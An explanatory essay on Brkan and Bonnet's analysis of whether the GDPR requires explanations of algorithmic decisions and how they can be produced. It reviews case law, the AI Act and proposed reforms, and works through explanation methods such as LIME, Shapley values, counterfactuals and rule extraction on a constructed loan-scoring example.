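# Brkan and Bonnet on whether the GDPR's explanations of algorithmic decisions are legally and technically feasible

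## The article and the legal duty to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, has applied since May 2018. A few of its provisions concern decisions that computers make about people, as when a bank's software turns down a loan or a recruiter's software discards an application. The GDPR calls the person whose data the software uses the "data subject" and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the "controller". For years lawyers disagreed about whether data subjects have a "right to explanation", which would entitle them to ask the controller why a decision came out as it did.

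In 2020 Maja Brkan, a specialist in EU law at Maastricht University, and the computer scientist Grégory Bonnet published *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation of Algorithmic Decisions* in the European Journal of Risk Regulation. They ask whether a controller can honour the right to explanation, if it exists, when the system is a neural network whose learned parameters mean nothing to a human reader, or when the company treats the system's workings as a trade secret. The subtitle mentions "fata morganas", a kind of mirage, and Brkan and Bonnet examine whether the right is one. They draw on law and on explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

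Brkan later became a judge at the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, in 2021 and a professor at Maastricht in 2023, and in September 2025 her fellow judges elected her to act as an advocate general at the court, advising on cases that national courts refer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Election of the Judges called upon to perform the duties* (2025). In Maastricht University's interview *The right person*, she said that national authorities have to explain the decisions they take with high-risk algorithms and that people can always ask for a human to review them. She also said that, as far as she knew, the victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had no idea an algorithm was involved.

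### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13, 14 and 15 each require a controller that uses automated decision-making to give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must provide this information on its own initiative, whether it collects the data directly from the person or obtains it elsewhere. Under Article 15, people may request it.

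Article 22 deals with the decisions themselves. In principle it spares a person any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that rest on a statute, which is the usual case with public authorities, the safeguards have to come from the statute. (Brkan's "always" in the interview is therefore somewhat broader than the text of Article 22.)

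The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves, which is the source of much of the dispute.

### Does the right exist?

No single article of the GDPR states the right to an explanation, so Brkan and Bonnet derive it from several parts read together. They start with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which binds controllers, and interpret it in light of the data subject's right to contest the decision. If she does not know why the bank turned her down, she cannot point out that the software used an old address or penalised her for a characteristic that discrimination law protects. Information that leaves out the reasons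 is therefore hardly "meaningful". They argue that the phrase, read with Article 22, has to include the reasons for the decision, and that Recital 71 confirms the legislators intended this. The 2020 article summarises the argument, which Brkan had made at length in an earlier publication.

A right to contest a decision does not quite imply a right to know the reasons for it. People who don't know the reasons can still ask a human to review the file and can send new evidence that they pay their bills. But they cannot challenge the specific mistake, which is why Brkan and Bonnet write of exercising the right "effectively".

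Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi make the best-known case against the right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They point out that the European Parliament wanted an explanation among the safeguards in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the recital. The legislator presumably moved it on purpose, and a court that read it back into the article would undo that choice. They also argue from timing. A controller owes the information under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same wording, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", and the same words in the same law ought to mean the same thing. On this reading, the data subject may learn what kind of system the bank uses and roughly what it takes into account,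 but not why the bank refused her.

Brkan and Bonnet do not discuss the drafting history in their 2020 article, and their argument from purpose does not refute arguments based on it. One side relies on the drafters' choices and the other on what the text has to achieve. EU courts commonly give considerable weight to purpose, so the outcome was less open than the literature suggested.

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), raise a different objection, which no court can settle by interpretation. They think that even if the right exists, it is probably the wrong remedy. Using an explanation takes time, expertise and money that most people can't spare. They compare explanations to privacy notices, which people accept without reading. Many algorithmic harms also fall on groups, and a person who sees only her own case cannot tell that the system treats people like her worse than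 others. Edwards and Veale would rather put the effort into duties that bind the controller before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification. Brkan and Bonnet mention this criticism in one sentence, but they treat it as an objection about how hard machine-learning systems are to explain and leave out the point that a feasible explanation could still be useless to the person who receives it.

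### Which decisions the duty covers

Brkan and Bonnet limit the right to an explanation to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Someone who sees an advertisement for shoes has no right to know why the system picked that brand for her, but she can find out what data the advertiser holds about her. The decision must also be based on personal data, because the duty to explain comes from a data protection law.

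Brkan and Bonnet say much less about the word "solely" in Article 22, though it may exclude more decisions than the other two conditions together. If a bank employee looks at the score and then decides, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and the controller can argue that it has no obligations under these provisions. The EU's data protection authorities tried to limit this loophole in their 2018 guidelines, which say that merely rubber-stamping the output does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Article 22 still does not cover the many cases in which a caseworker honestly considers a machine's recommendation and mostly follows it. Brkan and Bonnet define an algorithmic decision as one taken partly or completely with the help of an algorithm, so much of what they discuss falls outside Article 22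 as it stands.

The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), its judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, and when the applicant asked how the agency had reached the score, it described its method only in outline. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party "draws strongly" on it when it concludes, refuses or ends a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could get no explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the lender would not have the information to give one. National courts still have to work out how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and the ruling may well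 not cover a score that is only one of many documents the lender considers.

Brkan and Bonnet argue that the legislators should have used the word "algorithmic" instead of "automated". To a computer scientist, an automated process follows steps that a human has fixed in advance. A university that ranks candidates by their average school marks and admits them from the top has automated its admissions, and anyone who knows the rule can explain the result completely. An autonomous process receives only a goal and works out the steps itself. If the university trains a neural network on school records to identify the best students, no human has chosen the variables, the thresholds or the way they combine. "Algorithmic" covers both kinds of process. If "automated" is read in the computer scientist's sense, the GDPR would apply only to systems that are easy to explain, yet the regulation's examples,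 such as predicting someone's performance at work or economic situation, belong to the autonomous kind.

This is a fair point about vocabulary, but it has had little legal effect. Lawyers read "automated" as "without a human", and nobody seems to have persuaded a court that a neural network falls outside Article 22 because it is too sophisticated to count as automated. The distinction still matters because the duty to explain is much harder to meet for some systems than for others, although the law treats them alike.

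A more serious complaint is that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation when a system uses no personal data, however badly its decision harms them. If a dataset mixes personal and other data, the GDPR applies to the personal part, or to the whole if the two can't be separated. Brkan and Bonnet imagine an autonomous car that collects only information about the weather, the road, the distance to other vehicles and the grip of its tyres. It miscalculates the braking distance on an icy road, and a passenger is severely injured. They also imagine a farming algorithm that gets the dose of pesticide wrong, making people who eat the crop ill. They propose that the legislator grant a right to an explanation to anyone whom an algorithmic decision affects legally or significantly, whatever data it used.

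The examples are not ideal for the purpose because in both somebody gets hurt and can sue for damages, and the court can then order the other side to produce evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, provides for such orders and treats software as a product. A harder case for the present law would be a health authority that closes a clinic because software working from anonymised statistics forecasts too few patients. People would lose a service that matters to them, but they would have no injury to sue over, and the GDPR would give them no way to ask for the reasons.

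### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Nearly five years after the article appeared, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract for EUR 10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, even though the refusal was based on poor creditworthiness. The agency disclosed nothing more after losing, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that it had done enough,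 and CK sued again.

The Viennese court now asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

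In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs between languages. The French and Dutch versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important, while the English "meaningful" can also imply that people can understand it. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and required the information to satisfy all of them. It then considered the purpose of the information, with reasoning very close to Brkan and Bonnet's. The information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for it. Citing Recital 71 in support, the Court concluded that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation",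 which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case. The law therefore no longer supports the position of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that she is entitled only to information about the system in general.

The Court required the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step in the process is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The agency must also explain why the good score it sent CK differed from the one that lost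 her the contract. If it considers some of the information a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

The Court neither adopted the expert's list nor entirely rejected it. The formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, though the judgment does not forbid a controller from including it. The expert's list was closer to a file for an auditor than to the explanation for the customer that the judges had in mind.

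The formula, factor values and fixed intervals on the list look like parts of a points table, which Brkan and Bonnet would class as an automated system, fully explainable to anyone who knows its specification. If the agency used one, the leading European case on explaining algorithms involved hardly any technical difficulty, and the obstacle was the agency's unwillingness to explain. CK won a final judgment in 2019 but was still waiting for an adequate answer in February 2025, over a contract worth EUR 10 a month. Her case clearly illustrates Edwards and Veale's point about how much an individual remedy demands of the individual.

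### Three requests to policymakers

Brkan and Bonnet end by asking policymakers to clarify which type of explanation the GDPR requires, whether people should also receive explanations of decisions based on non-personal data, and whether the explanation may vary with the model.

The judges have answered most of the question of what type of explanation is required. They asked for reasons that a layperson can follow. The Court also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of its duty, so a bank that uses a neural network owes an explanation just as a bank that uses a points table does. The form of the explanation seems more flexible, since the judges said only that the national court "could" accept a counterfactual. They did not say what a controller should do if no available method gives a faithful account of its model.

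Explaining decisions based on non-personal data required new legislation, and the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI systems, partly provided it. Under Article 86, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to take a decision about her. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not require personal data. Nor does it require the decision to be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human decides on the basis of the system's output. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits, and it excludes critical infrastructure.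 Neither the car on the icy road nor the pesticide dose is covered. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs cases like CK's.

*The Right to Explanation* (2025), in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation, finds Article 86 of the AI Act innovative but structurally weak on enforceability and accountability. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, a compromise on amendments to the Act would postpone certain obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, in a later section headed "Remedies", so the postponement does not obviously change its date. But somebody who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may face an organisation whose supplier does not yet have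 to document how the system works.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the member states' first compromise in the Council, which seemed to drop the change to the article's structure. A narrower change to the exception for contracts remained in the Council of the European Union's draft mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under recital 38, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it just as well, but a controller with several equally effective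 automated options should use the least intrusive one.

This would make it lawful to fully automate more decisions, and since the exception comes with the safeguards of Article 22, more people would have grounds to ask for an explanation. Another part of the Council's draft, which could matter as much to them, would let controllers charge for or refuse access requests that they can show to be abusive, such as a request made to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. Since the Court based the right to explanation on the right of access, a controller could also try to avoid explaining a decision by arguing that the request is abusive.

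The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have enlarged the gap that Brkan and Bonnet describe. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on the final text can start only once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expected in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled on the GDPR and online privacy alone. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies in the wording that Brkan and Bonnet analysed.

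## Six ways to produce an explanation

A controller that owes an explanation has to get it from somewhere, and what it can get depends on how its system works and who can look inside. Brkan and Bonnet distinguish six types of explanation, and one constructed example is enough to try them all out. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, in which income and debts are in thousands of euros:

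score = 2 × income − 3 × debts − 10 (the last only if the postcode is on a list)

The bank approves everyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, debts of 5 and a listed postcode scores 35, so the bank refuses her. A neural network would be far harder to explain, but readers can check every explanation of this formula by hand.

### Traces, explanations and justifications

Every program can leave a trace, a record of the steps it carried out. The trace of this refusal is 60 − 15 − 10 = 35. Experts can work out from a trace how a system reached its decision, but most other people cannot. Brkan and Bonnet therefore distinguish traces from explanations and justifications, which an ordinary person can understand. An explanation describes how the system made the decision, and a justification describes why the decision was correct by some standard from outside computer science,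 such as fairness or legality.

In the loan example, the explanation might be that the applicant's postcode lowered her score by ten points and that she would otherwise have passed. The justification might be that people in the listed postcodes repay less often. The explanation is all she needs if the bank has her old address, but she will also want the justification if she thinks that no bank should score people by postcode.

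Brkan and Bonnet admit that the line between the two is blurred, and they doubt that anyone can define an explanation in the abstract. Instead, they cite the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and her colleagues, who say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. These are what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. For example, a neighbour across the street with the same income and debts might have got the loan because of a different postcode.

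How technical an explanation can be depends partly on who works with the system. Brkan and Bonnet call a system supervised if a trained operator runs it, as when a soldier directs a swarm of drones, and unsupervised if an untrained person uses it, as with Apple's Siri. (In machine learning, "supervised" instead refers to training on labelled examples.) Trained operators can follow an account of the system's internals more easily than untrained users can. For a supervised system, though, the explanation must also cover how far the operator influenced the decision. In some systems the human and the machine can take control from each other, so someone must first find out which of them was in control.

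The distinction does not fit credit decisions very well, because the explanation is for the loan applicant, who neither operates nor uses the bank's software.

### What each method needs

Brkan and Bonnet sort the methods by what they require. The two kinds of external method use a separate tool to analyse the system. A white-box tool needs the source code or a formal specification, while a black-box tool only sends inputs and observes the outputs. Reflexive methods are components of the system itself, which its designer adds on top of the decision-making module or builds into it.

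Access to a system's inner workings matters because the system makes a decision in several steps. It takes in data, interprets the situation, decides and then acts. A university that tells a student it rejected her because her chances of academic success were too low has explained what the decision rested on, but not how the software estimated those chances. In Brkan and Bonnet's comparison, white-box and reflexive methods can explain each step, whereas black-box methods only relate the inputs to the final output. Black-box methods also have trouble telling deliberate randomness from erratic behaviour. Their great advantage is that they work on almost any system, including neural networks. Reflexive methods work only on systems designed for them, and the built-in kind works only on systems that reason with explicit logic.

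Decisions that several systems make together are even harder to explain, especially if the systems have different owners and some cannot produce explanations. Brkan and Bonnet leave open how to combine the partial explanations. A lender whose software uses a score from an agency like SCHUFA already has a small version of this problem.

### Proving what the system can never do

Property checking is the white-box type. The tool examines the code or specification and proves that something always or never happens. For the example bank, it can prove that nobody with an income below 20 gets a loan. Debts and a listed postcode can only lower the score, so the score never exceeds twice the income, which is less than 40 for these applicants. The bank could publish this result before anyone applies, but it doesn't help the refused applicant, whose income is 30.

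Such proofs often take a great deal of computation. Brkan and Bonnet also consider them unsuitable for neural networks, whose decisions depend mostly on learned parameters, although a footnote mentions attempts to adapt the technique. Those attempts have since grown into a field with its own international contest, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) covers the sixth round. But even for a neural network, a proved property describes the system in general and is seldom the reason for a particular refusal.

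### Systems built to explain themselves

An interpretable trace comes from a module on top of the part that makes the decisions. The module puts the trace into ordinary language: "Your income earned 60 points. Your debts cost you 15 and your postcode 10, which left you 5 points short." More elaborate modules add the goal behind an action, for instance that the system did B because A was its goal and required B. (The article's text calls this an explanation in advance, but a program leaves a trace only when it runs, and the article's final table rightly lists it as one that comes after the decision.)

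Interpretable traces work where a human has chosen the criteria. But in a neural network that rates borrowers, a single number may combine postcode and date of birth, and Brkan and Bonnet point out that such a number is hard to interpret.

To provide arguments for and against a decision, the designer has to build the explanation into the program's reasoning. In a simple version, the designer writes the possible grounds for refusal into the program, so a university's system can show that an applicant ranks 211th for only 200 places. In formal argumentation, which is more ambitious, the program sets out the arguments for and against each possible decision and records which arguments attack which. It may, for instance, accept a decision only if every argument against it has a counterargument. Čyras and colleagues, whom Brkan and Bonnet cite, model this as a dispute between two fictitious opponents.

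In the loan example, the case for approval is that an income of 30 earns 60 points. The opponent objects that debts take away 15, but the remaining 45 would still be enough. The opponent then adds that the postcode takes away another 10, and since the file contains no evidence against this, the case for approval fails. If the applicant can show that she moved out of the listed area before she applied, that objection fails and she gets the loan. This makes the method attractive for contesting decisions, because people can see which argument they have to defeat.

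Someone has to supply the arguments, and in 2020 no automated method could do so for every kind of application. Language models have made this easier. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, which draws its explanations from generated networks of supporting and attacking arguments, similar to the approach of Čyras and colleagues. Asking a language model to write out its reasoning would be simpler, but models sometimes leave out factors that affected their answer.

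### Probing the system from outside

The other three types are black-box methods, and all of them start by trying out variations of the input.

A local explanation identifies the main factors behind one decision. The best-known tool is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, base on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME generates variations of the case, asks the model about each, and gives more weight to the variations that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula g to the answers f of the model by minimising

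Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the variations and π(z) is the closeness weight, which falls off exponentially with the square of the distance. A limit on the number of factors in g keeps the result readable.

For the loan, LIME might generate one applicant with an income of 31, debts of 5 and a listed postcode, and another with an income of 30, debts of 4 and an unlisted postcode. The bank's system would return 37 and 48. From enough such results, LIME would recover the formula's exact weights of 2, −3 and −10, because the formula is linear. With a neural network, the weights hold only for applicants similar to the real one, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is very irregular even among those, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. Brkan and Bonnet worry that probing the system for every individual could take a long time. Ribeiro and colleagues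 needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image-recognition network, so the time is probably acceptable for credit scoring.

The weights show how the score would change if a factor changed, but not how much each factor contributed to this refusal. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors. A reference applicant with an income of 32, debts of 4 and an unlisted postcode scores 52, which is 17 points more than the refused applicant. The refused applicant's lower income accounts for 4 of those points, her higher debts for 3 and her postcode for 10.

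This is simple subtraction because each factor works independently of the others. Suppose instead that the postcode penalty applied only to people with debts above 4.5. Going from the reference applicant to the refused one, changing the debts first removes 3 points, and then changing the postcode removes 10. In the opposite order, changing the postcode removes nothing, and then changing the debts removes 13. Shapley values average over all possible orders, which gives −8 for the debts and −5 for the postcode.

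Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only this one satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing factor must receive nothing, and a factor's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the factor matters as much or more, whatever the other factors are. LIME can produce the same values if it weights its samples in a particular way, but its usual weighting does not. The number of combinations to try doubles with every additional factor, so most tools only estimate the result. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which Brkan and Bonnet cite, gives a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees.

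Whoever computes Shapley values has to choose the reference, and that choice can change the explanation. If the refused applicant is compared with someone who also lives in a listed postcode but has an income of 36 and debts of 4, and therefore scores 50, the applicant's income accounts for −12, her debts for −3 and her postcode for nothing. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, produced the same effect in a simulation of credit records. One refused applicant's main problem was a recent serious payment default when the reference was a broad sample of people who had just passed, but heavy use of revolving credit when the reference was people who had just passed with payment histories more like the applicant's. The choice matters in practice because American lenders must give people the principal reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin,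 Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to select those reasons by their average Shapley contribution.

Counterfactual explanations, which Brkan and Bonnet call "counter-factual faithfulness", state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They recommend giving counterfactuals for all automated decisions, whether or not the law requires it, because people can use them without understanding the model. Wachter and Mittelstadt also co-wrote, with a third author, a paper denying that the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

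The applicant in the constructed example would have got her loan with an income of 32.5, with debts of 3.33 or with an unlisted postcode, which would have raised her score to 45. To find the smallest sufficient change automatically, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. As the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all factors, each divided by how much that factor typically varies in the data. In euros, the change in debts is the smaller one (1,670 against 2,500). But if incomes typically vary by 10,000 and debts by 2,000, the distances are about 0.83 for the debts and 0.25 for the income, and the bank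 would advise her to earn more.

An unrestricted search can give impossible values for yes-or-no factors like the postcode, such as telling the applicant to live in a postcode that is half on the list. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then fixed race at 0 and at 1 in separate runs and kept the closer result. For every black student in their sample, the counterfactual now included a change of race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A factor may also matter when the counterfactual leaves it out. If the bank tells the applicant only that an income of 32.5 would have been enough, she cannot conclude that her postcode played no part, which is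 one reason to give several counterfactuals.

Decision decompilation uses the results of probing to build a simple program that imitates the system. For the loan, the program would require income minus 1.5 times debts to be at least 20, or at least 25 in a listed postcode. The applicant's figure is 22.5, so she would have passed if her postcode had not been listed.

Brkan and Bonnet's main example of this type is LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to create fictitious cases close to the real one. The aim is for half of them to have the same outcome as the real case and half the opposite. LORE then fits a decision tree to these cases and extracts the rule that covers the real case, along with the smallest changes to the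 rule that reverse the outcome. In Guidotti and colleagues' illustration, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is to refuse people aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000. The loan would be approved if the applicant were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000, or had a car and a job as a clerk.

An ordinary decision tree tests one factor at a time. For the constructed bank, it would find partial rules, such as refusing anyone in a listed postcode with an income below 31 and debts of 4 or more. These rules are true but miss many refusals. Finding the exact rule requires a tree that can combine income and debts in a single test, which Guidotti and colleagues allow for. Brkan and Bonnet value decompilation because it approximates the whole logic of a decision instead of treating the factors separately. They also list LORE among the local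 explanations because its tree imitates the system only near one case, so the boundary between decompilation and local explanation is not very sharp.

### How Brkan and Bonnet rate the six types

| Type | Technical feasibility | Feasibility of overcoming legal obstacles | Correspondence with the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property checking | Moderate | Difficult | Low |
| Interpretable traces | Difficult | Moderate | High |
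| Local explanation | Easy | Easy | High |
| Counterfactual explanation | Easy | Easy | High |
| Decision decompilation | Easy | Easy | High |
| Pro and con arguments | Difficult | Moderate | Medium |

The middle column concerns obstacles such as trade secrets, and "Easy" means that they hardly get in the way.

The technical ratings mostly follow from what each method requires. The black-box types are easy because nobody has to redesign the system or read its code. Interpretable traces and arguments are difficult because designers have to plan the system around them from the start, and Brkan and Bonnet doubt that the law could reasonably force designers to do so. Property checking works on systems not designed for it, but it requires a lot of computation and either the code or a specification.

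For the last column, Brkan and Bonnet ask whether an average person without training in computer science could understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision. Property checking does badly because it describes the program in general and mainly experts can understand its results. Interpretable traces rate "High" because they are simple, but only where the criteria are clear in advance. Local explanations show which factors mattered most in the person's case. Counterfactuals show what difference a given factor made, which may also help in judging whether the decision was fair. The Court of Justice later suggested this form of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

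Brkan and Bonnet think arguments could help with complex decisions, such as when a public authority follows its own precedents, but they add "at least theoretically" because such systems are hard to build. This difficulty is the only drawback they mention in discussing how well arguments fit the GDPR, and the first column already includes it.

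## Checking whether an explanation is correct and useful

Three of the four types of explanation that Brkan and Bonnet rate "High" for correspondence with the GDPR come from tools that only test a system from outside. Earlier in the article, they give an example of how an explanation based on outside observation can be wrong. In 1948 the cyberneticist William Grey Walter built two tortoise robots, Elmer and Elsie. Each had light sensors and a small lamp on its front that came on when the sensors detected no light. A tortoise walked towards any light it detected and otherwise wandered at random. In front of a mirror, it detected the reflection of its own lamp and turned towards it, which switched the lamp off. With the reflection gone, the tortoise began to wander and the lamp came on again. This cycle repeated so quickly that the robot shook. Walter remarked that the tortoises seemed to dance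 when they recognised themselves, which anybody who didn't know the wiring could have believed.

### Internal and external descriptions

Self-recognition belongs to what Brkan and Bonnet call an external description, which uses terms that an observer chooses after watching the system. An internal description uses the designer's terms, such as the source code or a neural network's learned weights. The two descriptions can differ. Suppose medical software recommends a drug. According to the internal description, the software selected the drug with the lowest risk for the patient. An observer may notice that it also selected the drug that costs the hospital least, although nobody programmed the software to consider cost.

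| | External description | Internal description |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Needs only observed behaviour; covers side effects | More accurate |
| Drawbacks | "Not necessarily correct" | Needs source code or parameters |

The patient would certainly want to know about the cost, but the observer may have found a coincidence, since the safest drug may happen to be cheap. To find out, someone has to try cases in which the safest drug is expensive. Walter could have tested his tortoises similarly by replacing the mirror with a blinking lamp, which would presumably have made them dance too. An outside account is much more reliable when it comes from experiments than from watching. An internal description is more accurate, but it is of little use to a loan applicant if it consists of a million learned weights.

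An explanation can also be accurate about one part of a decision and leave out the part that went wrong. In Brkan and Bonnet's example, the university tells the rejected student that her humanities marks are below a critical threshold, but not where the threshold came from. If the software misread one of her marks when it took in the data, the explanation would correctly describe how the software made its decision but would not reveal the mistake. A black-box method could show that the mark mattered, but not that the software had misread it.

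### Do the ratings fit the article's own argument?

Brkan and Bonnet suggest that an explanation under the GDPR should be causal, because people need to know what caused a decision to challenge it. They add that machine learning and most recent explanation methods are more about correlations. It is therefore surprising that they rate all three black-box types "High".

A bank's data may well show only a correlation between where people live and how often they repay, but the bank can still test whether the postcode lowered this applicant's score. The objection from causality is weaker than it looks because it treats these as the same question. If the bank changes only the postcode in the constructed example and runs the program again, the applicant gets the loan, and she can use this result to contest the decision. LIME's weights and the small programs that imitate a system also come from such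 experiments, but they are approximations and can be wrong about her case.

A more serious problem is that black-box methods skip the steps between input and output. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, argue that the reasons for an output always include both the data and the procedure. An election result, for instance, depends on the ballots and on how the majority is computed. A counterfactual covers the data but hardly the procedure, and the Court of Justice has since asked for the "procedure and principles actually applied".

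Kirat and colleagues also object that the article does not detail the basis and method of its technical feasibility ratings. This is fair. Brkan and Bonnet give reasons for the ratings but do not define a scale. A reader cannot tell how much computing time or redesign separates "Moderate" from "Difficult", so another expert could not repeat the exercise and compare results.

The GDPR column has a stated test, so the criticism doesn't apply to it, but Brkan and Bonnet use the test unevenly. They rate interpretable traces "High" even though traces don't work for neural networks, so the rating must mean that a trace suits the GDPR wherever someone can produce one. By that standard, arguments for and against a decision should also get "High" instead of "Medium". Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, even consider arguments the best type of explanation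 for legal uses, because a legal conclusion holds only until somebody produces a stronger reason against it. But they list testing the method in courts as an open challenge, so their case rests on its resemblance to legal reasoning rather than on results.

The best defence of the "High" ratings is that the GDPR does not require a complete explanation. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, point out that European law treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, while researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as an end in itself. If the purpose is to contest a decision, a loan applicant only needs to learn that she was refused because of her postcode, not how the software stores postcodes. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also take the GDPR to imply that an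 average person should be able to understand the explanation, and any such explanation of a neural network has to simplify.

This defence works for incomplete explanations but not for incorrect ones. If the bank tells the applicant that her debts were the problem when the real problem was her postcode, she will collect statements from her other lenders and not mention that she has moved. The "High" rating for the black-box types is justified only if somebody has checked that the explanation is true of the model. Chung and colleagues fear that nobody will check, and that the legal duty will become a box-ticking exercise.

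### When explanations disagree

Checking is difficult partly because several different explanations of the same decision can all be correct. Shapley values compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant. Her postcode was the main factor with the first reference used so far, and her income was the main factor with the second. A third reference applicant, with an income of 30, debts of 2 and a listed postcode, scores 60 − 6 − 10 = 44 and gets the loan. The refused applicant has the same income and also has a listed postcode, so the contributions are 0 for income and postcode and −9 for debts. Her debts are now the entire explanation, although the model has not changed.

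All three results are correct. Each explains why she scored lower than a different person, so an explanation of this kind is incomplete unless it also describes the reference. A counterfactual needs no reference. A controller could also deliberately choose a reference that makes the explanation misleading.

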